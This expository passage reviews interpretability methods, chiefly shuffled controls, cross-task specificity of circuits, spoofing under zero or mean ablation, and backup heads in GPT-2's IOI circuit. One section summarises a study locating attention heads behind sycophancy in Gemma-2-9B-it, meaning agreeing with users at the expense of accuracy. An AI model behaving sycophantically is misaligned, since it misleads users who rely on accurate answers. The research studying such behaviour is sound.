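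Kousar and Zia first replaced a block's output with its average over 256 images. This is the same as adding a perturbation to the residual stream equal to the average output minus the actual one. They then added the same perturbation with its channels shuffled, so that (3, −1, 0.5) might become (0.5, 3, −1). The shuffled perturbation has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer matches what the block computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled one, the content of the block's output matters. They call the difference in damage the content effect.

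They ran both versions on 50,000 images, using ten different shuffles for each block. The smallest model has 12 blocks of the kind they ablated and classifies 82.19% of the images correctly. These are the results for four of the blocks, labelled by stage and position.

| Block | Accuracy lost, real ablation | Accuracy lost, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| L2B4 | 1.13 points | 1.29 points |
| L2B5 | 0.58 points | 0.62 points |
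| L3B3 | 0.23 points | 0.04 points |
| L2B1 | 0.08 points | 0.11 points |

At L2B4, which a scan would rank as the most important block in the model, meaningless perturbations of the same size did slightly more damage than the real ablation. L3B3 was the only block that lost significantly more accuracy from the real ablation than from the perturbations. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Kousar and Zia had decided before these runs to treat anything within 0.10 points of zero as negligible.

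The ranking seems mostly to reflect where the network is fragile. The perturbations to L2B5 and L2B1 were about the same size relative to the residual stream, but the one to L2B5 reduced accuracy seven times as much. L2B5 is an attention block and L2B1 is a Mamba block, but attention blocks always come later in a stage in MambaVision, so the difference could be due to position rather than block type.

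Kousar and Zia showed that the shuffling test can detect content by applying it to two image models that use attention without Mamba blocks. The real and shuffled ablations did significantly different amounts of damage in seven of 12 layers in DeiT-Small and eight of 12 blocks in Swin-T. In most of these the real ablation did more damage, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small, although in a few the shuffled one did.

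MambaVision's content effects are small partly because its losses are small. Removing a block from the smallest version caused an average loss of only 0.34 points, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T, and a block whose removal does so little damage can't have a large content effect. Kousar and Zia therefore also divided the typical content effect by the typical damage. On this scale, 0 means that shuffled perturbations reproduce all the damage, and 1 means that content effects are as large as the damage. The smallest MambaVision scored 0.20, Swin-T scored 0.24 and DeiT-Small scored 0.91. These scores vary too widely to support a good guess about where GPT-2 small would fall. Huang didn't run a shuffled control, and the layer-matched heads don't replace one, because heads in the same layer can write outputs of very different sizes.

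The MambaVision results also weaken the case for scoring by log-probability. Removing L3B3 lowered accuracy but raised the average probability of the correct class, so a scan scored by log-probability could have treated the block as harmful. Kousar and Zia attribute such disagreements to changes in the model's overall confidence. They recommend also recording the correct class's rank, which a general shift in confidence doesn't change.

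Finally, Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks in the smallest model at once. Accuracy fell by 20.58 points, about seven times the sum of the six individual losses. Shuffled perturbations of all six blocks lowered accuracy by only 7.81 points, even when they used the same shuffle throughout each stage so that the perturbations still lined up with one another. The attention blocks do compute something that the model's accuracy depends on, but removing them one at a time revealed very little of this dependence.

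## Comparing damage to the target task with damage to other tasks

A component that every task needs will look important in a scan of any single task, and Huang's arithmetic check was too weak to rule this out. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a broader comparison on six tasks and five models. They found that ablating the heads and MLP blocks selected for a task damaged performance on that task barely more than ablating those selected for a different task.

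### How the study selected components

Li and Subramani selected components with two attribution methods, which estimate the importance of all components together, and then used ablation to test whether the selected components mattered. They did not run an ablation scan, so their study doesn't measure a scan's precision, but their test applies to any list of important components.

The first method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). It estimates the effect of activation patching without patching each component separately. It multiplies the change in a component's output between two contrasting prompts by the gradient, which is the answer's sensitivity to small changes in that output. The method averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts because the gradient at a single point can be near zero even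 for a component that matters.

Relevance patching, from *RelP* (2025), uses the same product but replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal passed backwards through the layers from the answer. Each layer passes all the credit it receives to the layer before it, so the total stays the same.

The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects in a passage, and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. Every model did better than chance on every task.

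For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani listed the 10% of heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as every component that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then zeroed the whole circuit at once and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but at least 229,376 neurons.

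### Necessity and the specificity gap

Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a matched control drawn from outside it. Their measure of necessity is the extra damage as a share of the intact model's accuracy:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

The specificity gap compares circuits with one another. For a task A, it is

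specificity gap = accuracy lost on A without A's own circuit − average accuracy lost on A without each other task's circuit

Suppose a model gets 90% of additions right. It gets 20% without the addition circuit and 65% without a matched random set. Necessity is (65 − 20) / 90, or 0.5, so the circuit easily passes that test. But suppose that removing the circuits for the other five tasks, one at a time, lowers accuracy on addition by 72, 68, 71, 66 and 73 points. The average drop is 70 points, the same as from removing the addition circuit, so the specificity gap is zero. On average, the model needs the other circuits for addition as much as it needs the addition circuit.

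Huang's comparison removed the same heads on two different tasks, but one task may be easier to disrupt than the other. The specificity gap instead compares the effects of different removals on the same task, so a task that is easy to disrupt doesn't automatically look like one with a specific circuit.

### Two very different results

These are the averages over the five models and six tasks. The last column shows how much of a typical example's own list belongs to the task's circuit.

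| Units | Selection method | Necessity | Specificity gap | Share of an example's list in the circuit (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

The circuit in the first row is the clearest case of passing one test and failing the other. Removing it reduced accuracy by more than the control did, by a margin of over half the model's original accuracy, but removing another task's circuit would have done almost the same damage. The RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks are a weaker case, because removing them did only slightly more damage than removing random sets. Their gap of 5.4 points also comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points each, compared with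 between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three models.

The neuron circuits were far more specific on average, but not for every task. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Boolean logic showed low necessity with both kinds of unit, perhaps because some of the models already did little better than guessing between true and false.

Mean ablation gave similar results, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. The contrast therefore doesn't come from using zero as the replacement value.

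### Parts that every task needs

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks did similar damage because they contained many of the same components. Li and Subramani measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 20 components each and share 10, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. Pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average index of 0.56, and in Gemma 2 the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. Neuron circuits hardly overlapped, except those for the two ARC sets, which contain the same kind of question.

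The selected components depended more on the method than on the task. When EAP-IG and RelP selected heads and MLP blocks for the same task, the two circuits overlapped little, with an average index of 0.23. Whether a component is found to be "in the circuit for addition" can therefore depend as much on the method as on the task.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks and the other three attention heads. Li and Subramani looked at where the heads attend when the model is about to answer, using 16 prompts per task:

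- L4H10 puts 76% of its attention on the marker that opens the text, which is the same in every prompt. Researchers call such a head an attention sink.
- L15H18 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt. It often picks out the tokens that matter, such as the digits in a sum or the names in IOI.
- L9H21 divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt. In multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer labels more than most heads do.

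Two of the heads therefore seem to find relevant tokens whatever the task is. Li and Subramani suggest that the 14 MLP blocks do general work too, such as storing knowledge and turning tokens into a more useful form, but they didn't examine what the blocks compute.

General-purpose parts like these are another source of over-identification. They serve nearly everything the model does, whereas a supporting component may serve only a few related behaviours. A general-purpose part passes a necessity test for addition because it would pass one for any task, like the 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped all three games. The matched control doesn't remove these parts from the list. Most of them are already in the circuit, so a random set from outside it will contain few, and the comparison makes the circuit look even more important.

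To test whether removing the shared components from the list solves the problem, Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit, then ablated each group separately. They used a stricter version of the circuits, in which a component had to appear in every example's list. For most tasks, ablating the components exclusive to a circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. Some of these components may be noise from the attribution method, and others may help with the task without being enough to support it.

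Addition was the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Perhaps this is because addition was the only one of the six tasks that required arithmetic, while several of the others involved finding a name or a label in the prompt. A component's absence from the other circuits can therefore be a clue that it is specific to a task, but this clue was reliable for only one of the six tasks.

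### Why smaller units are more specific

An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. If addition depends on 30 of them and IOI on a different 30, removing the whole block will damage both tasks. Removing an attention head can likewise damage two tasks that rely on different features within it, since networks can store more features than they have dimensions.

Small units also vary more from one example to the next. Two sums may need the same MLP block but different neurons in it, depending on the digits. The block then appears on both examples' lists, but each of those neurons appears on only one. This would explain why neuron circuits, though specific to the task, contain only about 4% of the neurons that the method flags as important for a typical example.

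The EAP-IG circuit for addition in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Zeroing it disables about 92% of the model's MLP neurons, whereas the neuron circuit for addition contains only 851 neurons, or 0.4%. A model without 24 of its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task, so the lack of specificity isn't surprising. Only two MLP blocks remain for the matched control, so it can't match the circuit in component type. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, leaving none for the control.

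The specificity gap for neurons also depended on how much was removed. When Li and Subramani started from the top 30% of neurons on each example instead of the top 10%, the gap fell to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and 14.8 under RelP. Part of the contrast between neurons and larger components may therefore come from how much of the network each ablation disables. A comparison that removed equal shares of the network would help separate this effect from that of component type.

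Li and Subramani also tested features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to pick out patterns that a person can recognise. They used Gemma 2 2B, whose publicly available autoencoders have 425,984 features in total. The specificity gap averaged 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. A task's circuit covered an average of 17.3% of an example's list, up from 9.4% for neurons, but most of this improvement came from addition. For heads and MLP blocks, coverage was at least 91% on every task.

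Features did make the circuits smaller, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. They also best illustrate the problem with keeping only components that recur across prompts. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top features for each prompt separately lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A list of only the recurring features would therefore be stable but omit the ones that select the name.

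### False hits or reusable machinery

Treating a shared component as a failure of selection assumes that each task should have its own parts, an assumption Li and Subramani themselves question. Training may favour operations that a model can reuse, such as finding a relevant item in the prompt, and reuse may help the model handle new tasks. In that case, L15H18 would be a real part of how Llama adds, even though Llama also uses it for IOI.

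Whether the head counts as a false hit depends on the question being asked, as it did with the chip's clock. Someone who wants to edit only the model's arithmetic needs to know that other tasks also use the head, because changing it could affect them too.

A shared component may also do different work in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models statements about which arrows connect three points, then asked about one of the arrows. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they edited an early internal state, without changing the written question, so that the model answered about a different arrow. The same later heads then responded to the new arrow instead of the old one. Ablation would show that both tasks need these heads, but not that the heads pass on different facts in each.

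They also tested whether the effect of one head on another depends on the task. They measured how a later head responds to changes in an earlier one, before and after the edit, and used the measurements to predict its response to a new change. Predictions from the matching condition had 53.6% less squared error than predictions from an average of the two conditions in Gemma, but only 5.0% less in Qwen. The evidence that context changes how these heads interact is therefore much stronger in Gemma. The two tasks were also closely related, so the result gives little reason to think that the MLP blocks shared by addition and science questions function differently in each task.

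Shared components don't show that two tasks use the same algorithm either. Earlier researchers found that in GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for IOI and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their heads, and took this as evidence that the two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani object that overlap is also high between tasks as different as addition and science questions. The earlier researchers may still be right, but they would need to show that their two tasks overlap more than unrelated tasks do.

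### Selecting heads for specificity

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that a scan can look for task-specific heads from the start. Quirke zeroed heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested six kinds of prompt: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, times and factual recall. A head's score was its damage to the target task minus its largest damage to any other task. This is stricter than subtracting the average damage to the other tasks, because a head that badly harms even one of them gets a low score.

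The top five heads were cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. In two others, ablating them damaged the target task but also did broader harm, and in the remaining three they failed the test. This is much better than the result Li and Subramani found for heads and MLP blocks, but the two studies selected components differently. Quirke left out MLP blocks, kept at most five heads and chose them for selectivity, while Li and Subramani took the most important tenth of all components and tested specificity afterwards.

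Quirke's result shows that subtracting damage to other tasks can keep general-purpose parts from filling a shortlist. The subtraction can't exclude every such part, since a head that none of the other five tasks needs may still matter for grammar or translation. It also doesn't show what the selected heads do.

Specificity can also vary between models on the same task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined a task in which the model must supply a year later than the starting year. In Pythia 1B, ablating five heads that attend to the starting decade lowered accuracy by 68.6 points, while ablating any other set tested lowered it by less than one point. In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating general previous-token heads did more damage than ablating the heads chosen for the task. The Pythia result is good evidence for a specialised circuit in that model, but it gives no reason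 to expect one in OLMoE.

### The most damaging head in a study of sycophancy

The same problem arises for behaviours that matter outside the laboratory. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure and told it to play three kinds of sycophant: one who agrees out of warmth, one who wants approval and one who fears conflict. They then ablated attention heads in six layers.

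Damage was measured by KL divergence, which is zero if an ablation leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they shift. The specificity ratio is the damage from zero ablation divided by the damage from mean ablation.

| Head | Damage from zeroing: warmth | Approval | Conflict | Specificity ratio, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.36, 0.30, 0.30 |
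| H3 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2.59, 0.97, 1.68 |
| H9 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 1.32, 1.05, 0.92 |
| H10 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 10.8, 10.7, 8.2 |
| H11 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 6.65, 12.3, 7.6 |
| H15 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 4.90, 1.94, 4.89 |

H1 ranks first by damage, but Jain and colleagues class it as a general head because its ratio is low. They consider H10 and H11 the most specific to sycophancy in this layer, although H10 ranks only fifth in the table by damage in the warmth condition. Both heads have high ratios for all three kinds of sycophancy, so neither is specific to one kind.

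However, the ratio is a doubtful guide to specificity. A ratio of 10.8 means that inserting the head's average output did less than a tenth of the damage of inserting zero, so the average was a fairly good replacement. Jain and colleagues read a high ratio as a sign of the opposite, that the average cannot replace what the head does. For H1, inserting the average did about three times as much damage as inserting zero, which fits poorly with their description of H1 as a head that the average can stand in for. The ratio also compares two ways of ablating a head on the same prompts. Testing whether H1 is specific to sycophancy would require comparing the damage from ablating it on sycophantic prompts with the damage on other prompts.

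Jain and colleagues did compare the three kinds of sycophancy with one another. Of the 96 heads they tested, 26 did more than 1.5 times as much damage in the warmth condition as in the other two on average. No head met that standard for approval or conflict. They take this as evidence that warm agreement has some dedicated heads. But zeroing any of the six heads in the table did more damage in the warmth condition than in either of the others, so the model's predictions there may just be easier to disturb. Dividing each head's damage by the average damage in the same condition would show whether the 26 heads still stand out.

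## How the replacement value inflates importance scores

In the sycophancy study, zeroing a head often did a very different amount of damage from inserting its average output. Both methods remove everything the head computed about the current prompt, so some of the damage must come from the replacement value itself. Li and Janson proposed a way to minimize this extra damage. They found that, under the usual methods, the extra damage accounted for most of the importance score of a typical component in GPT-2 small.

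### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson call the increase in loss from an ablation the ablation loss gap. They measure loss by KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, rather than from the correct answers. The intact model therefore has zero loss, and the gap is the average KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions. Even an ablation that corrected one of the model's mistakes would widen the gap, because it would change a prediction.

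An ablation can widen the gap through deletion, which removes information about the current input that later layers would have used. It can also widen the gap through spoofing, in which the replacement value adds information that causes damage. The added information may lead later layers to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may contradict the outputs of other components and give later layers a combination that never occurred in training.

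To illustrate the difference, Li and Janson imagine a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Suppose the intact classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99%. If an ablation deleted the component's information without adding anything false, the best remaining prediction would be 50% for each label, a loss of 0.64 nats. If the experimenter instead inserted the component's output on the other input, the classifier would give the wrong label 99%, a loss of 4.50 nats. Resample ablation would insert the wrong output half the time and the right one half the time, for an average loss of 2.25 nats. More than two thirds of that would be spoofing. (In the original example the classifier is completely certain, so a single wrong replacement makes the loss infinite.)

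Spoofing also depends on how similar the prompts are. The IOI prompts use several sentence templates, so resample ablation may replace a head's output at the word "bone" with its output at an unrelated word in a sentence about an argument. Li and Janson found that resample ablation did a lot of damage on IOI but relatively little on the task of completing a year with a later one, where the prompts share a template and most of their words.

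### A component that always outputs 5

Suppose a component outputs 5 on every input, and the next layer subtracts 5 from its input. The component carries no information, because its output never changes. Yet zero ablation makes the next layer produce −5 instead of 0, which could disrupt every later layer, so a scan would rank the component as vital. Mean ablation inserts 5, which changes nothing, and the component would rank as irrelevant. An engineer could remove both the component and the subtraction without changing the network's behavior.

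Mean ablation can inflate importance scores too. Suppose another component outputs 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half, and the next layer subtracts 5 and squares the result. The answer is 1 either way, so the difference between 4 and 6 doesn't affect later layers. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average, 5, which the component never produces, and the answer becomes 0.

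| Component's output | Next layer | Normal result | After zero ablation | After mean ablation | After resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | Subtracts 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or 6 | Subtracts 5, then squares | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 |

Resample ablation gets both of these components right, but it fails on the two-input classifier, where the component's output does matter.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a head's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Many supporting components may contribute mostly through their average, so zero ablation may flag too many components. For example, if every prompt in a scan is Python code, a component that detects Python will have much the same output on all of them, so zero ablation would probably flag it but mean ablation would not.

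Zero ablation is still useful for finding out what happens when a component is removed. Someone who plans to delete the component that always outputs 5 and leave the rest of the network alone needs to know that the network will break. *Thinking Sparks!* chooses zero ablation to test the effect of switching off a group of heads completely, and reports that the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

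### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation to measure how well the model could do without the component's information. It replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular input.

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a smaller gap. The proof is short:

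1. Put a constant a in place of the component's output on every input, and call the resulting average loss g(a).
2. The optimal constant a* is the one with the lowest average loss, so g(a*) is no larger than g(a) for any a. This covers zero and mean ablation, since each inserts a constant.
3. Resample ablation inserts random values. The draw doesn't depend on the current input, so the average loss is an average of g(a) over the values drawn.
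4. An average can't be smaller than the smallest number in it, and none of these numbers is smaller than g(a*). The gap for resample ablation is therefore at least as large as the optimal gap.

Step 3 requires the replacement value to be independent of the input. Otherwise, an experimenter could replace each output with itself and get a gap of zero. The proof therefore doesn't cover activation patching, where the replacement depends on the input.

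The proof also shows that the excess damage comes from spoofing. Zero, the average, a random draw and the optimal constant all delete the same information, which is everything the component computed about the current input. So if zero does nine units of damage and the optimal constant does one, the other eight must come from spoofing. The remaining unit may also include some spoofing, because even the best constant can give later layers misleading input.

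Mean ablation is a special case of optimal ablation. Li and Janson show that the average is the best constant if the later layers respond linearly to the component and loss is measured by squared error. Real networks are far from linear, so the average can be a poor choice.

### How much spoofing the usual methods add

Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, one at a time. They also tested counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching that replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

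| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the zero-ablation score was about nine times the optimal gap, so spoofing caused at least 89% of the score. By the same reasoning, spoofing caused at least 67% of the mean-ablation score and 82% of the resample-ablation score.

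The last column measures how closely each method's ranking agrees with that of counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson consider this the best of the earlier methods because its replacement fits the rest of the sentence. Optimal ablation agrees with it most and zero ablation least. But counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, because it inserts information about the wrong names. For the median component, its gap was close to that of optimal ablation, but its average gap was more than eight times as large. Counterfactual ablation must therefore do far more damage than optimal ablation for a few components, perhaps because they carry the names.

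Li and Janson found a clearer sign of over-identification in factual recall. They gave GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They corrupted the subject, restored the normal output of a few layers, and measured how much of the lost probability of "Paris" came back. Earlier researchers had corrupted the subject with random noise, which made most components look slightly important. When Li and Janson used a fitted constant instead, they found large effects for a few components and almost none for most.

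For example, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% with noise and 42.6% with the constant. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% with noise but only 1.7% with the constant. A threshold of 5% would have flagged many of these middle layers with noise and few or none with the constant.

### When inflation changes the list

Inflated scores can produce false hits, depending on how a researcher chooses which components to flag. In the invented example below, the researcher flags every component that scores above 0.03.

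| Component | Damage from deletion alone | Score if spoofing multiplies all damage by nine | Score if spoofing varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.040 | 0.360 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.300 |
| D | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.020 |

Only A passes the threshold on deletion alone. If spoofing multiplies every score by nine, B and C pass as well, but the order stays the same. A researcher who takes the top two components will still choose A and B, and one who multiplies the threshold by nine will still flag only A. Uniform inflation therefore causes false hits only when the threshold is a fixed score.

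If spoofing varies between components, the ranking can change too. In the last column, C comes first though its information hardly matters, so a researcher who takes the top two will choose C and A. C could be like the component that always outputs 5, with an output that is large on average but varies very little.

The IOI results show that the inflation in GPT-2 small is uneven. The zero ablation ranking had a correlation of 0.590 with the counterfactual ablation ranking, while the optimal ablation ranking had a correlation of 0.907. If zero ablation had multiplied every optimal gap by the same number, the zero and optimal rankings would be identical, and so would these correlations. The correlations cover all 156 components, so they don't show how much the top of the list changed.

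### Cases where the choice hardly mattered

Several later studies found that the highest-ranked components changed little with the replacement value. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their effect on factual recall. The first MLP block ranked first whether its output was replaced with zero, its average or its output on another prompt, although the size of the effects varied.

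*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Zeroing them did only about 12% more damage than mean ablation, a difference within the variation between test samples. But the study otherwise used zero ablation, and it compared the two methods only on heads it had already selected. Heads that cause a lot of damage when removed may well look important under any method, so the comparison doesn't show whether mean ablation would have selected the same five, or whether zero ablation inflates the scores of less important heads.

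The most persuasive case is *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studied off-by-one addition. Each prompt contains examples whose answers are one too high, and the model has to follow the pattern. The study replaced the outputs of a set of heads with zeros, with averages, and with the heads' outputs on a matching prompt of ordinary sums. With all three replacements, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. The ablation seems to have removed the "add one" step and left the rest intact, since a model disrupted by inconsistent information would be very unlikely to get every ordinary sum right.

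Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions about specificity with zero ablation as with mean ablation. But *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components to maintain performance when it zeroed the rest, and *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found notably different components with zero and mean ablation.

### A head whose effect disappeared

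An independent researcher reported a sharper disagreement in a forum post. They had trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that activated when a word or phrase appeared a second time. To find out which head in that layer activated the feature, they ablated the heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences that each contained a repeat.

| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
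|---|---|---|
| L12H3 | −57% | +7% |
| L12H0 | −19% | +4% |
| L12H6 | −12% | +1% |
| L12H2 | About 0% | +14% |

Zeroing L12H3 cut the feature by more than half, and the researcher had begun writing it up as the head that drives the feature. But mean ablation of the same head didn't cut the feature at all. The researcher attributes the difference to the head never having output exactly zero during training, which made the model behave unpredictably when the head was zeroed.

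The methods didn't always disagree. Ablating L12H6 reduced a different feature, one that responds to repeated phrasing, by about 30% under both.

The researcher warns against relying on the exact figures, which come from one run on one layer of one model. They didn't test resample ablation or natural text. The mean-ablation result also doesn't establish that L12H3 is irrelevant, because several heads may each contribute a little, or other heads may take over when it is ablated.

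Another possibility is that mean ablation missed a head that does drive the feature. The researcher averaged L12H3's output over the same sequences, all of which contained a repeat. If the head detects that a word has occurred before, some of that signal may remain in the average, just as an average over IOI prompts still encodes that a name occurs twice. Averaging over sequences without repeats would test this.

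### The price of a fitted constant

Optimal ablation takes more work than inserting zero or an average. Li and Janson start each constant at the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent, the method used to train the network itself. A scan requires doing this separately for every component, with a different constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt. If the adjustment stops before reaching the best constant, the measured gap will be too large. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), reports that the running time becomes impractical as models grow.

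*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) offers a possible shortcut for single units. It approximates the loss by a quadratic curve around the unit's normal output, which gives the best constant without any training:

c* = (Σ hₛaₛ − Σ gₛ) / Σ hₛ

Here aₛ is the unit's output on example s, gₛ is the slope of the loss at that output, and hₛ is the curvature of the loss there, or how fast the slope changes. The slopes are zero with the loss that Li and Janson use, because it measures how far predictions move from those of the intact model and so is at its minimum when the model is intact. The formula then gives an average of the unit's outputs weighted by curvature, so the most sensitive examples count most. The approximation is probably less accurate when the constant is far from the unit's normal output.

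Another way to avoid spoofing is to train the network with dropout, which zeroes random parts of the network so that later layers learn to handle zeros. But Li and Janson point out that retraining produces a different network from the one under study. Dropout also tends to spread the same work over many components, which makes it harder to tell which of them is responsible.

Independent tests have not clearly favoured optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues searched for circuits using a gradient-based method with several replacement values. They scored each circuit by how far its behaviour departed from the full model's (0 is perfect). On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the circuits scored 0.03 with counterfactual replacements, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal constants, compared with 0.75 for random circuits.

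However, Mueller and colleagues also used counterfactual replacements in the scoring, which favoured circuits found the same way. Li and Janson recommend fitting the constants together with the circuit, but Mueller and colleagues fitted them separately to save computing time. In a model they had built to contain a known circuit, averages and optimal constants ranked the true connections slightly better than counterfactual replacements did. Their results suggest that optimal constants gain little over averages in this kind of search, but are weaker evidence that counterfactual replacements are better than both.

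Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, because a component that normally identifies the input exactly may have no neutral value that means "unknown". They also acknowledge that a fitted constant could activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, making the component look less important than it is. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because a model that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

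A fitted constant can also hide a real dependence, because it minimises average loss and so fits common cases better than rare ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, kept the heads of the published IOI circuit and ablated everything outside it. With optimal constants, the circuit chose the same name as the full model on almost every prompt the model got right, but on only 10.0% of those the model got wrong. Agreement on the wrong answers was 15.2% with averages and 40.6% with resample ablation, although resample ablation also lowered agreement on the correct answers to 91.2%.

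The omitted heads do affect these errors. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 head outputs, each at a particular position, the share of errors reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. That experiment used mean ablation. The model got only 225 of the 26,000 new prompts wrong, so the errors would barely affect an average loss.

For two of the four IOI circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested, optimal constants reproduced slightly more of the model's errors than averages did. But a scan that averages damage over all prompts could give a very low score to a head that decides the answer on the 1% of prompts that the model gets wrong, so a researcher explaining those mistakes should score those prompts separately.

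## Contributors a scan misses because other components take over

A head can get a low score even if it matters on almost every prompt, because other heads may take over its function when it is ablated. A scan can therefore miss some important components as well as flag many unimportant ones. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues ablated all three heads that normally copy the answer on the IOI task, and the model did almost as well as before.

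### The IOI circuit and its backup heads

The table shows what the seven groups of heads in the IOI circuit do on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Group | Heads | Role on this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
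| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

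Wang and colleagues found the name movers with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with the one it produces on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along routes to the logits that don't pass through another attention head. The other heads still received their normal inputs, so they couldn't make up for the change. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced the logit difference between the two names.

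Wang and colleagues then checked whether they had missed other heads with the same function by ablating all three name movers at once and letting the other heads' outputs change in response. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model, found new heads that contributed directly to the answer, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

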